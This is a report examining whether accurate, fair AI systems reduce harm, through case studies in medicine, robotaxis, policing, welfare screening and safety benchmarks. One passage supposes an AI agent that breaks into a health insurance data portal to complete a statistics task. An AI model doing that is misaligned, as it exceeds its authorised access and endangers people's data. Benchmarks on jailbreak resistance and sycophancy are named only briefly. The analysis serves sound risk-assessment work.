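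The other additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, in which case the women benefited from earlier treatment. Some may never have caused any trouble, so treating them would have been unnecessary. Gommers and colleagues found that the AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. This makes the possibility of unnecessary treatment less worrying. Counting cancers at the next round of screening, and eventually deaths, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

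AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. This would be useful even if the AI prevented no harm, because a country short of radiologists could use the time saved to screen more women. The headline is wrong about interval cancers, as the AI group had fewer of them.

### Crashes involving driverless taxis

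Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The latest peer-reviewed comparison listed on the company's website is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Its authors work for Waymo.

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury.

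The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies must report even trivial scrapes by driverless cars, while people often don't report crashes at all. To account for this, the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about only 22% of them.

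Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Judging crashes from short written reports is subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a "yes" would tend to make Waymo look worse.

Estimates of the human crash rate depend heavily on which drivers are used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while IIHS estimates 1.27. IIHS counted the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and added an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The two also counted Waymo's own crashes differently. Waymo found that its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there, and IIHS found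 76% fewer, so the conclusion that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on accepting Waymo's benchmark.

A more awkward problem is that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an inflated airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

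IIHS is more independent than Waymo, but it relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven, and two of its three researchers had helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. It couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company because the others don't publish enough mileage data. The IIHS data include 50 Cruise crashes that someone would probably or possibly have reported, and Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The public therefore has good evidence about Waymo, which chose to provide it, but much less about companies that may be more dangerous.

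Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could crash less per mile and still increase total crashes if they add enough traffic. Waymo answers that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80%, but the threshold seems to be higher. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, each human-driven mile they replace prevents 82% of the injury crashes expected in that mile, while each new mile adds 18% of what a human-driven mile would. They would have to add about 4.6 new miles for every mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Empty trips between passengers add some miles, but probably not that many.

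Teoh and colleagues also warn that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a car "safe", since the human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A sober, careful driver who switches to a robotaxi would gain less safety than the average driver would.

### A sepsis alert that clinicians answered

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors hospital records and alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis.

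Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS in five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients, according to Physician's Weekly (2022). They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before anyone had started antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Among patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk, the difference was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

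TREWS had correctly flagged every patient in the comparison, so its alerts were equally accurate for both groups. The groups differed in the response to those alerts, and even an accurate alert can't save a patient if nobody reads it.

However, the alerts were not randomly assigned to get a quick response. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway. Or they may respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but only those the hospitals had recorded. Several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells the technology.

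Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study is better evidence for responding quickly to sepsis than for TREWS itself. Some clinicians who confirmed an alert might have noticed the sepsis without it. A trial could test this by running the system on every ward but showing alerts on only a randomly chosen half.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, and 73% within three hours. To achieve this, the designers followed clinicians' suggestion and made the version at one hospital wait for a sign of organ trouble before raising an alert. This compromise gave staff less warning but presumably fewer false alarms.

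### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, offers a rival sepsis model that many more hospitals use. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, excluding scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports an AUC of 63%, compared with 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and guessing scores 50%.

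The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it flagged about 275 people, of whom 33 had sepsis and about 242 did not. The table compares these results with those of TREWS.

| | TREWS | Epic model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients flagged, out of 100 | 82 | 33 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 38% | 12% |
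| Alerts needed to catch those patients | About 216 | About 275 |
| Staff response | Evaluated 89% of alerts | Acknowledged 13% of alerts at one health system in 2023 |

The comparison is rough because the studies identified sepsis in different ways. A "correct" TREWS alert, for example, is one that a clinician evaluated and confirmed.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was mostly about what the model should predict. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

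The model's score depends on the timing of the data as much as on the definition. The comment *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a later analysis in which the model scored 87% on all the data, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had largely learned to detect signs that doctors were already worried. If these scores are also AUCs, as seems likely, it was barely better than guessing before the blood culture order, when a warning would have been most useful.

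In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had adopted a more standard definition of sepsis for the model, made it rely less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. These changes address the main criticisms of the model, but it would take a study of patients to find out whether they reduce deaths.

None of these tests of the Epic model counted deaths either. Wong and colleagues showed that it performed worse than its developer had reported, and that hospitals relying on it would miss many patients with sepsis. The model didn't necessarily harm those patients, since doctors usually look for sepsis themselves. More likely harms were indirect, such as time wasted on false alarms and clinicians getting used to ignoring alerts.

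### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can also predict its target accurately and still do harm because the target is wrong. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from specialist nurses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, which the health systems used as a proxy for how ill the patient would be.

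The researchers studied the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy, or even its calibration by race, would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses.

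This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Some Black patients had difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, and some trusted doctors less or were offered less treatment. The software correctly predicted that they would cost less, so it gave them lower priority for help, even though their costs were low partly because they had not received enough help before.

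Obermeyer and colleagues then calculated the effect of replacing healthier white patients in the programme with sicker Black patients until the gap in illness at the cut-off disappeared. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the software's developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the gap in illness shrank by 84%.

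This is some of the clearest evidence that a good score can hide harm, but the researchers measured who was ill and who was selected, not what happened to the patients who missed out. The 46.5% figure also comes from a simulation. If the extra care did little good, the unfairness was real but did little harm to health, but if it prevented heart attacks or hospital stays, Black patients had more of these than they should have.

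A simple target for accuracy in predicting costs would have made matters worse. If two patients have equally bad diabetes, but one will cost $9,000 next year and the other $7,000, a crude model might give both the same score, while a more accurate one would rank the second patient lower.

### Doctors who get used to AI

Some harm appears only when the AI is switched off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The researchers mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months afterwards.

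| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the clinics introduced it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the clinics introduced it | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the clinics introduced it | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it reflects a loss of skill, doctors overlooked adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 examined without AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying, although beginners might react differently.

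In the study in the third row, doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. They may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, though that would be remarkable after three months. The later patients may also simply have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed, since the clinics did far more examinations in the second period. The study is a good reason to watch for deskilling, but it does not yet prove that AI causes it.

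If the effect is real, an assessment of the software alone would miss it. The software could stay just as accurate while patients fared worse whenever it broke down or their doctor moved to a clinic without it. A hospital could check for this by having doctors do some examinations without AI and comparing their results over time.

### What else had to go right

Accuracy helped in some of these cases but not others, and a hospital or regulator could have checked for most of the reasons it didn't help.

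| System | What its performance figures left out | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish mammography AI | Whether the additional cancers would have done harm | Count cancers at the next screening, and deaths |
| Waymo's taxis | How much traffic they add | Record new and empty miles as well as crashes per mile |
| TREWS | Whether staff act on alerts | Measure response times on each ward |
| Epic's sepsis model | Whether the warning comes before doctors suspect sepsis | Leave out predictions made after a blood test or treatment |
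| Cost prediction software | Whether cost reflects illness in every group | Compare the health of patients with the same score |
| Colonoscopy AI | What doctors can do without it | Measure detection on days without AI |

The target is probably the most important factor, because greater accuracy makes a bad target more harmful. In the mammography trial, the target was a cancer that a doctor could confirm with a biopsy, and nearly everyone involved wanted to find it. Organisations keep cost records and billing codes for other purposes. Developers use them as targets because they are cheap and plentiful, and seeing why they mislead takes some knowledge of how hospitals work.

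Even a model with a well-chosen prediction target reduces harm only if staff respond to its output, and their response depends partly on its accuracy. Staff who see seven false alarms for each real one have good reason to stop checking them, so a fairly small difference in the quality of the alerts could produce a large difference in harm. A hospital with too few nurses to respond may also get little benefit from an excellent model.

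Test results for an AI system apply only in settings that resemble the one where it was tested. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later check at several hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, so its warnings were worst at the hospitals that most needed them. Waymo's results also varied by location. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

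Accuracy still matters under these conditions. The Epic model missed most of the patients it was meant to identify, so it would have been little use even if clinicians had responded perfectly to its alerts. The mathematical proof that an accurate model can harm patients involved an unwise treatment policy, and nothing similar seems to have happened with mammography or TREWS. Where the target is right and people want the system to succeed, the evidence generally supports the assumption that better performance means less harm. But these few cases can't establish how often that assumption holds, because researchers tend to study systems that are either promising or notorious.

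### Rare harms and mixed causes

Outcome studies are bad at detecting rare harms. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. If Waymo's cars had the same rate, there would still be about a one in three chance of seeing no fatal crashes over that distance. A common rule of thumb is that if an event hasn't happened in n miles, its true rate could be as high as 3/n. For Waymo that is 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo acknowledges that even its much larger total mileage is too small to test for a difference in deaths.

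A clean record is almost no evidence that a system is safe from even rarer harms, such as a fault that makes every car in a fleet fail at once. Engineers have to look for such faults in the design, as they do in hazard studies of chemical plants.

The results also come late. Women joined the Swedish trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and the main results were published in January 2026. A hospital buying the software now would presumably get a newer version, which may be better but wasn't tested in the trial. Waymo avoids this delay by publishing figures regularly, but it combines crashes from many versions of its software, so a dangerous update could be hard to detect in the totals.

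The biggest limitation of these studies for framework designers is that they rarely isolate a single property. The Swedish trial compared screening with and without AI, so its result reflects the combined effect of the software's accuracy, the radiologists' skill and the rule for deciding who needed a second reader. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's success to the nurses and doctors who helped design it, but concedes that the two sepsis systems also differ in their training data, their targets and the support hospitals gave them. A comparison of only two systems cannot show which of these differences mattered.

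In principle, a trial could change one property at a time. Hospitals could all use the same sepsis model and randomly choose which wards see an explanation with each alert. But the trial would have to be very large. If explanations reduced deaths among sepsis patients from 15% to 14%, researchers would need nearly 40,000 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more after allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. Adams and colleagues had 6,877, identified by monitoring more than half a million people.

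## Case reports from policing, welfare and misuse

Researchers seldom run randomised trials of police software or fraud detection, and can't run them on criminals' use of AI. Much of the evidence in these fields comes from case reports, in which journalists, campaigners or agencies describe particular things that went wrong. These reports are a poor guide to how often harm happens, but they can show how it happened, and so whether a better tool would have prevented it.

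### Better algorithms and wrongful arrests

Face recognition has become much more accurate. When NIST (2018) tested 127 algorithms on a database of 26.6 million photos, 0.2% of searches failed, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. The best algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches of 12 million mugshots, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies.

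Wrongful arrests have nonetheless continued. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) described US police arresting innocent people after face recognition matches. The Post confirmed eight such arrests, seven of them of Black people, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* has a later list, which includes four arrests between October 2024 and August 2025. The list may be growing because police use the software more, or because reporters and lawyers now look for these cases. The Post had earlier obtained records from police departments in 15 states showing face recognition use in more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*.

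NIST's failure rate measures how often the software fails to return the right person when they are in the database. A wrongful arrest starts instead with the software suggesting somebody else. In criminal investigations, the software usually returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whether or not the suspect is in the database. If the suspect isn't, every face on the list is wrong, however good the algorithm is, and a human reviewer has to reject them all. The National Academies calculate that a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching faces has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one on a list of 50.

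Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the suspect is in the database in 600 of them. The table uses NIST's failure rates for 2014 and 2018, on the assumption that the reviewer always picks the suspect if he is on the list.

| | 4% failure rate | 0.2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect in the database but not on the list | 24 | 1 |
| Suspect not in the database | 400 | 400 |
| Searches in which the reviewer picks an innocent person | About 167 | About 158 |

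The algorithm's failure rate has fallen by 95%, but the number of innocent people picked has fallen by only about 5%. The improvement would matter much more if the database covered nearly everyone, though such a database would create other problems.

A wrong facial recognition match is only a lead, and an officer who checks it properly will usually drop it. In the cases the Post examined, some officers seemed to "abandon traditional policing standards and treat software suggestions as facts". They failed to check alibis and ignored physical differences, including one woman's pregnancy. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* therefore blames the police work. That is fair to the software as engineering, but a city deciding whether to buy it has to consider how its own police would use it.

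Greater accuracy could still prevent many of these arrests if police set a threshold, so that the software returns nobody unless the similarity is high. In a 2024 NIST test reported in ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), one algorithm missed only 0.15% of the people in the database at a false positive rate of 0.001. At that rate, fewer than one of the 400 hopeless searches above would return a wrong candidate, on average. Blurred images from a shop's security camera would give much worse results. A strict threshold would also lose some genuine leads, but a more accurate algorithm would lose fewer of them.

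### Unequal errors

False positives are also more common in some groups than others. NIST studied 189 algorithms and 18.27 million images for its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). According to the National Academies, many algorithms wrongly match women, very old and very young people, and people of African, East Asian or South Asian descent more often. The rate for one group can be ten to a thousand times the rate for another, depending on the algorithm. Some Chinese algorithms have lower rates for East Asian faces than for white faces, which suggests that the differences come partly from the training photos. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, these differences occur even with good photos, so better cameras won't remove them.

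*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology think tank ITIF, emphasises another NIST finding, that in database searches some of the most accurate algorithms had differences in false positives too small to detect. The two accounts are compatible, since a police force buys one algorithm, which may perform differently from the industry average.

Yet even an algorithm with equal error rates could lead to unequal arrests. Fortune cites a 2020 ACLU study that found police arrest Black people more often for minor crimes, so their faces are more likely to be in mugshot databases. Innocent Black people are therefore more likely to appear on a list of candidates. Eight arrests are far too few to determine how much of the disparity comes from the algorithm, the database or the officers.

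### Leads for police, and surveillance

Police have a strong case for using face recognition in ordinary investigations. For example, when a camera records a robbery and no witness knows the robber, the software can provide a name to check. The National Academies note that several agencies have reported leads they could not otherwise have obtained, and that the software can also help find missing people.

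The alternative to face recognition software is often a person comparing faces, which is also unreliable. In a test that the National Academies describe, people had three months to decide whether each of 20 pairs of photos showed the same person. Only 7 of 57 forensic examiners got every pair right, and none of 31 students did. Wrongful arrests might even increase if police gave up the software and relied more on witnesses' and colleagues' memories, but this is speculative because nobody has good figures for either method.

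When face recognition misses someone under surveillance, that person usually benefits. Protesters in Hong Kong wore masks in 2019 to block face recognition. Newer algorithms work better with poor photos and with pictures taken many years apart, which makes it harder to stay anonymous. For example, if a police database has photos of 2,000 people at a march and the system misses 40% of them, the police can identify 1,200. If an upgrade cuts the miss rate to 10%, they can identify 1,800.

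Whether that is harmful depends on what the police do with the names and on how many people stay at home because they expect to be identified. The second effect is especially hard to measure, so the claim that accuracy increases this harm rests mostly on reasoning and on cases like Nikolay Glukhin's, with little data. The reasoning is hard to dispute, though, and the anonymous commenter on NIST's draft made much the same point. According to MeriTalk's *New report calls on Biden to issue facial rec tech EO*, the National Academies' committee also considered that harm from misuse becomes more salient as the technology becomes more accurate.

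The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI sponsored the committee's work, so the committee had no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers. It concluded that poor performance and problematic use need different analysis and policies. It also recommended a risk management framework specifically for face recognition, and suggested that the framework list technical performance and civil liberties separately. A police force using such a framework could record that its cameras have a very low error rate and also that they seriously threaten free assembly.

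### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam officials tried to build nearly all the usual trustworthiness properties into Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city began designing it in 2019, the same year a scandal emerged over the national government's use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of Smart Check in June 2025. The fullest account is MIT Technology Review's, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

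Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this screening, so that investigators would disturb fewer people and find more errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since claimants have to repay any money they weren't entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

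The precautions were extensive. The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular factors. It used 15 factors, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, who both approved. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city explained that one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Staff also received training so that they wouldn't trust the model too much.

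The city then had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
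| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch people, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch people. As with COMPAS, no adjustment can equalise all four measures across the groups when the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

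To reduce the bias, the developers weighted past cases differently in training depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the chosen measure, but it widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the fourth measure and between parents and non-parents on the third. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

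The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and some other factors from Smart Check. The council still considered the project disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it called for an end to the project, but the city went ahead.

### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's register entry says April to July.) The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate. It was also biased in the opposite direction from the first version, wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. In late November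 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

The model flagged too many people because its training data overstated how common problems were. Over half of the 3,400 past investigations in that data had found a problem, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold for flagging would have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

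Some of that bias may have been due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance. According to Lighthouse Reports, no caseworkers screened applications independently during the pilot, so the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier record. Privacy law also prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its own staff ran the reporters' tests, and they could not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results. The pilot is good evidence that Smart Check was unproven, but weaker evidence that it discriminated against women.

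The city's entry in the register shows a risk of relying on documentation. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after stopping the pilot. The entry marks the model as out of use but still includes claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do.

### How each side reads the result

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, one of the pilot's data scientists, points out that stopping the pilot was also a choice, because the city went back to using caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than those caseworkers.

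Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, draws the opposite lesson. In his view, the city used every tool recommended for responsible AI and still continued with something "fundamentally a bad idea". He objects to judging people's future behaviour from data about the past. He also warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that caseworkers discriminate, but doesn't think that justifies automating their work.

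Both sides have a point, partly because they compare Smart Check with different things. If 30 of every 1,000 applicants commit fraud and caseworkers flag 70, at least 40 of the people they flag have committed none. A model that really was more accurate than caseworkers could spare some of them a home visit, so Berkers and de Koning are right that accuracy and fairness could reduce harm here. The council compared the model with a welfare system that investigates fewer people, which no improvement to the model would bring about. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, raised a third alternative, spending the money on more personal contact with the people the city was trying to reach. The city estimated the cost of Smart Check at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

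A defender of the AI RMF could reasonably call this a success, since the city tested the system in real conditions, found that it wasn't valid or fair, and withdrew it before it did much harm. That seems better than what happened with childcare benefits. But the model had passed its fairness and accuracy tests before the pilot began. If the city had relied on those results and skipped the pilot, it would have deployed an explainable, documented and supervised system that led it to investigate more people than before, for little benefit.

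### Attackers also want reliable tools

Cybercriminals and honest programmers both want an AI model that follows instructions and keeps working through a long task. Reliability, in NIST's sense of performing without failure, is therefore useful to both.

A more reliable model can increase harm even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. If one attempt in 1,000 works, an attacker can expect one success using a model that breaks down after 1,000 attempts, and ten using a model that lasts for 10,000.

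Reliable models also help defenders, for instance when they look for flaws in their own software, so more reliable models won't necessarily lead to more successful attacks overall. But whether reliability raises or lowers risk in a particular case depends on who is using the model.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and can close the accounts of people who misuse it. These safeguards are weaker for open models, which people can run and modify on their own machines. Potential victims can also protect themselves, whichever model the attacker uses, for example by installing security updates promptly. The most effective control may therefore be on the computers under attack, which an assessment of the model's properties would not cover.

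### When the AI system is the intruder

A capable system could also cause this kind of harm without a criminal directing it. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to collect statistics on health care. To finish the job, the agent breaks into the data portal of a public health insurance scheme, and the government finds out only three months later.

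Few of NIST's seven properties would clearly prevent this breach. Fairness is irrelevant. Accuracy in the everyday sense might make things worse, since a less accurate agent would be less likely to break in. An explanation of the agent's actions would help only if somebody read it in time to intervene. Transparency could help after the breach by shortening the three months before the government found out, which matters to anyone whose data are at risk.

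NIST's "secure and resilient" characteristic doesn't fit this case, because it concerns protecting an AI system from attack, and here the AI system breached the security of a portal. "Safe" doesn't fit well either, because NIST's definition doesn't easily cover unauthorised access to data.

Of the characteristics on the list, validity is the best candidate for preventing the breach. A valid system fulfils the requirements of its intended use, and any legitimate use surely requires not breaking into other people's computers. An agent that dependably respected that limit would not breach the portal. This is a fair defence of the list, but it works only if the developer has written the limit down and tested for it. Someone must first consider that an agent might break into a portal, which is the kind of possibility examined in a risk assessment. Restricting which outside systems the agent can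 reach would be a more direct control and would not depend on the agent's behaviour.

### What incident databases can count

Several organisations collect accounts of incidents such as the wrongful arrests. The AI Incident Database, for example, stores reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the news. Such collections help developers discover kinds of harm they hadn't considered, but the totals are easy to misread.

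Incidents vary in how much harm they cover. A single entry covers several wrongful arrests in different states, along with the Post's investigation of them. Entries can also contain errors. The same entry dates Detroit police's arrest of Robert Williams to 2022, although the ACLU sued over it in 2021.

A larger problem is the lack of a denominator, the number of times people used a system, with or without harm. The National Academies found no comprehensive data on how often US police use face recognition, how often it contributes to an arrest, or how many of those arrests are wrongful. Eight wrongful arrests would be 0.8% of 1,000 arrests made using face recognition, but only 0.008% of 100,000. Eight is also a minimum, because the Post found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, and defendants who don't know about it can't report its role in their arrest.

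Sorting incidents by cause can't show how much harm comes from a missing property and how much from the use itself in the 283 cases that Raji and colleagues collected, because they kept only failures. The eight arrests are also hard to sort by cause. In all eight, the software suggested the wrong person and the police failed to investigate properly, so one analyst could attribute every case to inaccuracy and another could attribute every case to the way people used the tool. Unless the coding rules allow two causes for one incident, the result depends on the analyst.

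Reporting is also likely to favour failures. When police arrest the wrong person, dropped charges or an alibi can prove the mistake, and a journalist has a clear story. The arrest of a correctly identified peaceful protester may look like ordinary policing, and someone who avoids a protest for fear of the cameras leaves no record. A database could therefore consist mostly of errors even if correct matches did more harm. Requiring police to log every search and its outcome would provide the total number of arrests against which to compare the errors, but finding out who stayed at home would require surveys of potential protesters.

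## Benchmark studies of general-purpose models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Researchers decide how many tests to run, so they can calculate how often a model fails, which they can't do from incident databases alone. They can also compare dozens of AI models on one property, or check whether models that do well on one property also do well on others. Benchmarks don't count actual harm, so any conclusion about risk also needs an argument linking scores to harm.

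### Models without a single purpose

One company may use a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to summarise medical notes, and another may use it to write advertisements. NIST's list of trustworthiness characteristics is hard to apply to such a model because NIST defines validity by a system's intended use.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) describes each system as having a "trustworthiness profile", a set of requirements that determine when it functions properly in its intended use. A border-control camera can have such a profile, but a general-purpose model would need a separate one for each use, and its developer doesn't know most of the uses in advance. The acceptable error rate differs between those uses, and many fairness measures don't apply until somebody uses the model to make decisions about people, such as ranking job applicants.

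The same ability can also help or harm. A model that can explain how viruses spread is useful to both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) points out that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents but could do more damage in malicious hands.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then combined each model's scores into one number:

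capability of model i = Σ wⱼ × zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's score on test j, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights wⱼ come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

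The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test, the correlation is 80%. In the table, a higher score always means the model looks safer.

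| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
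| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

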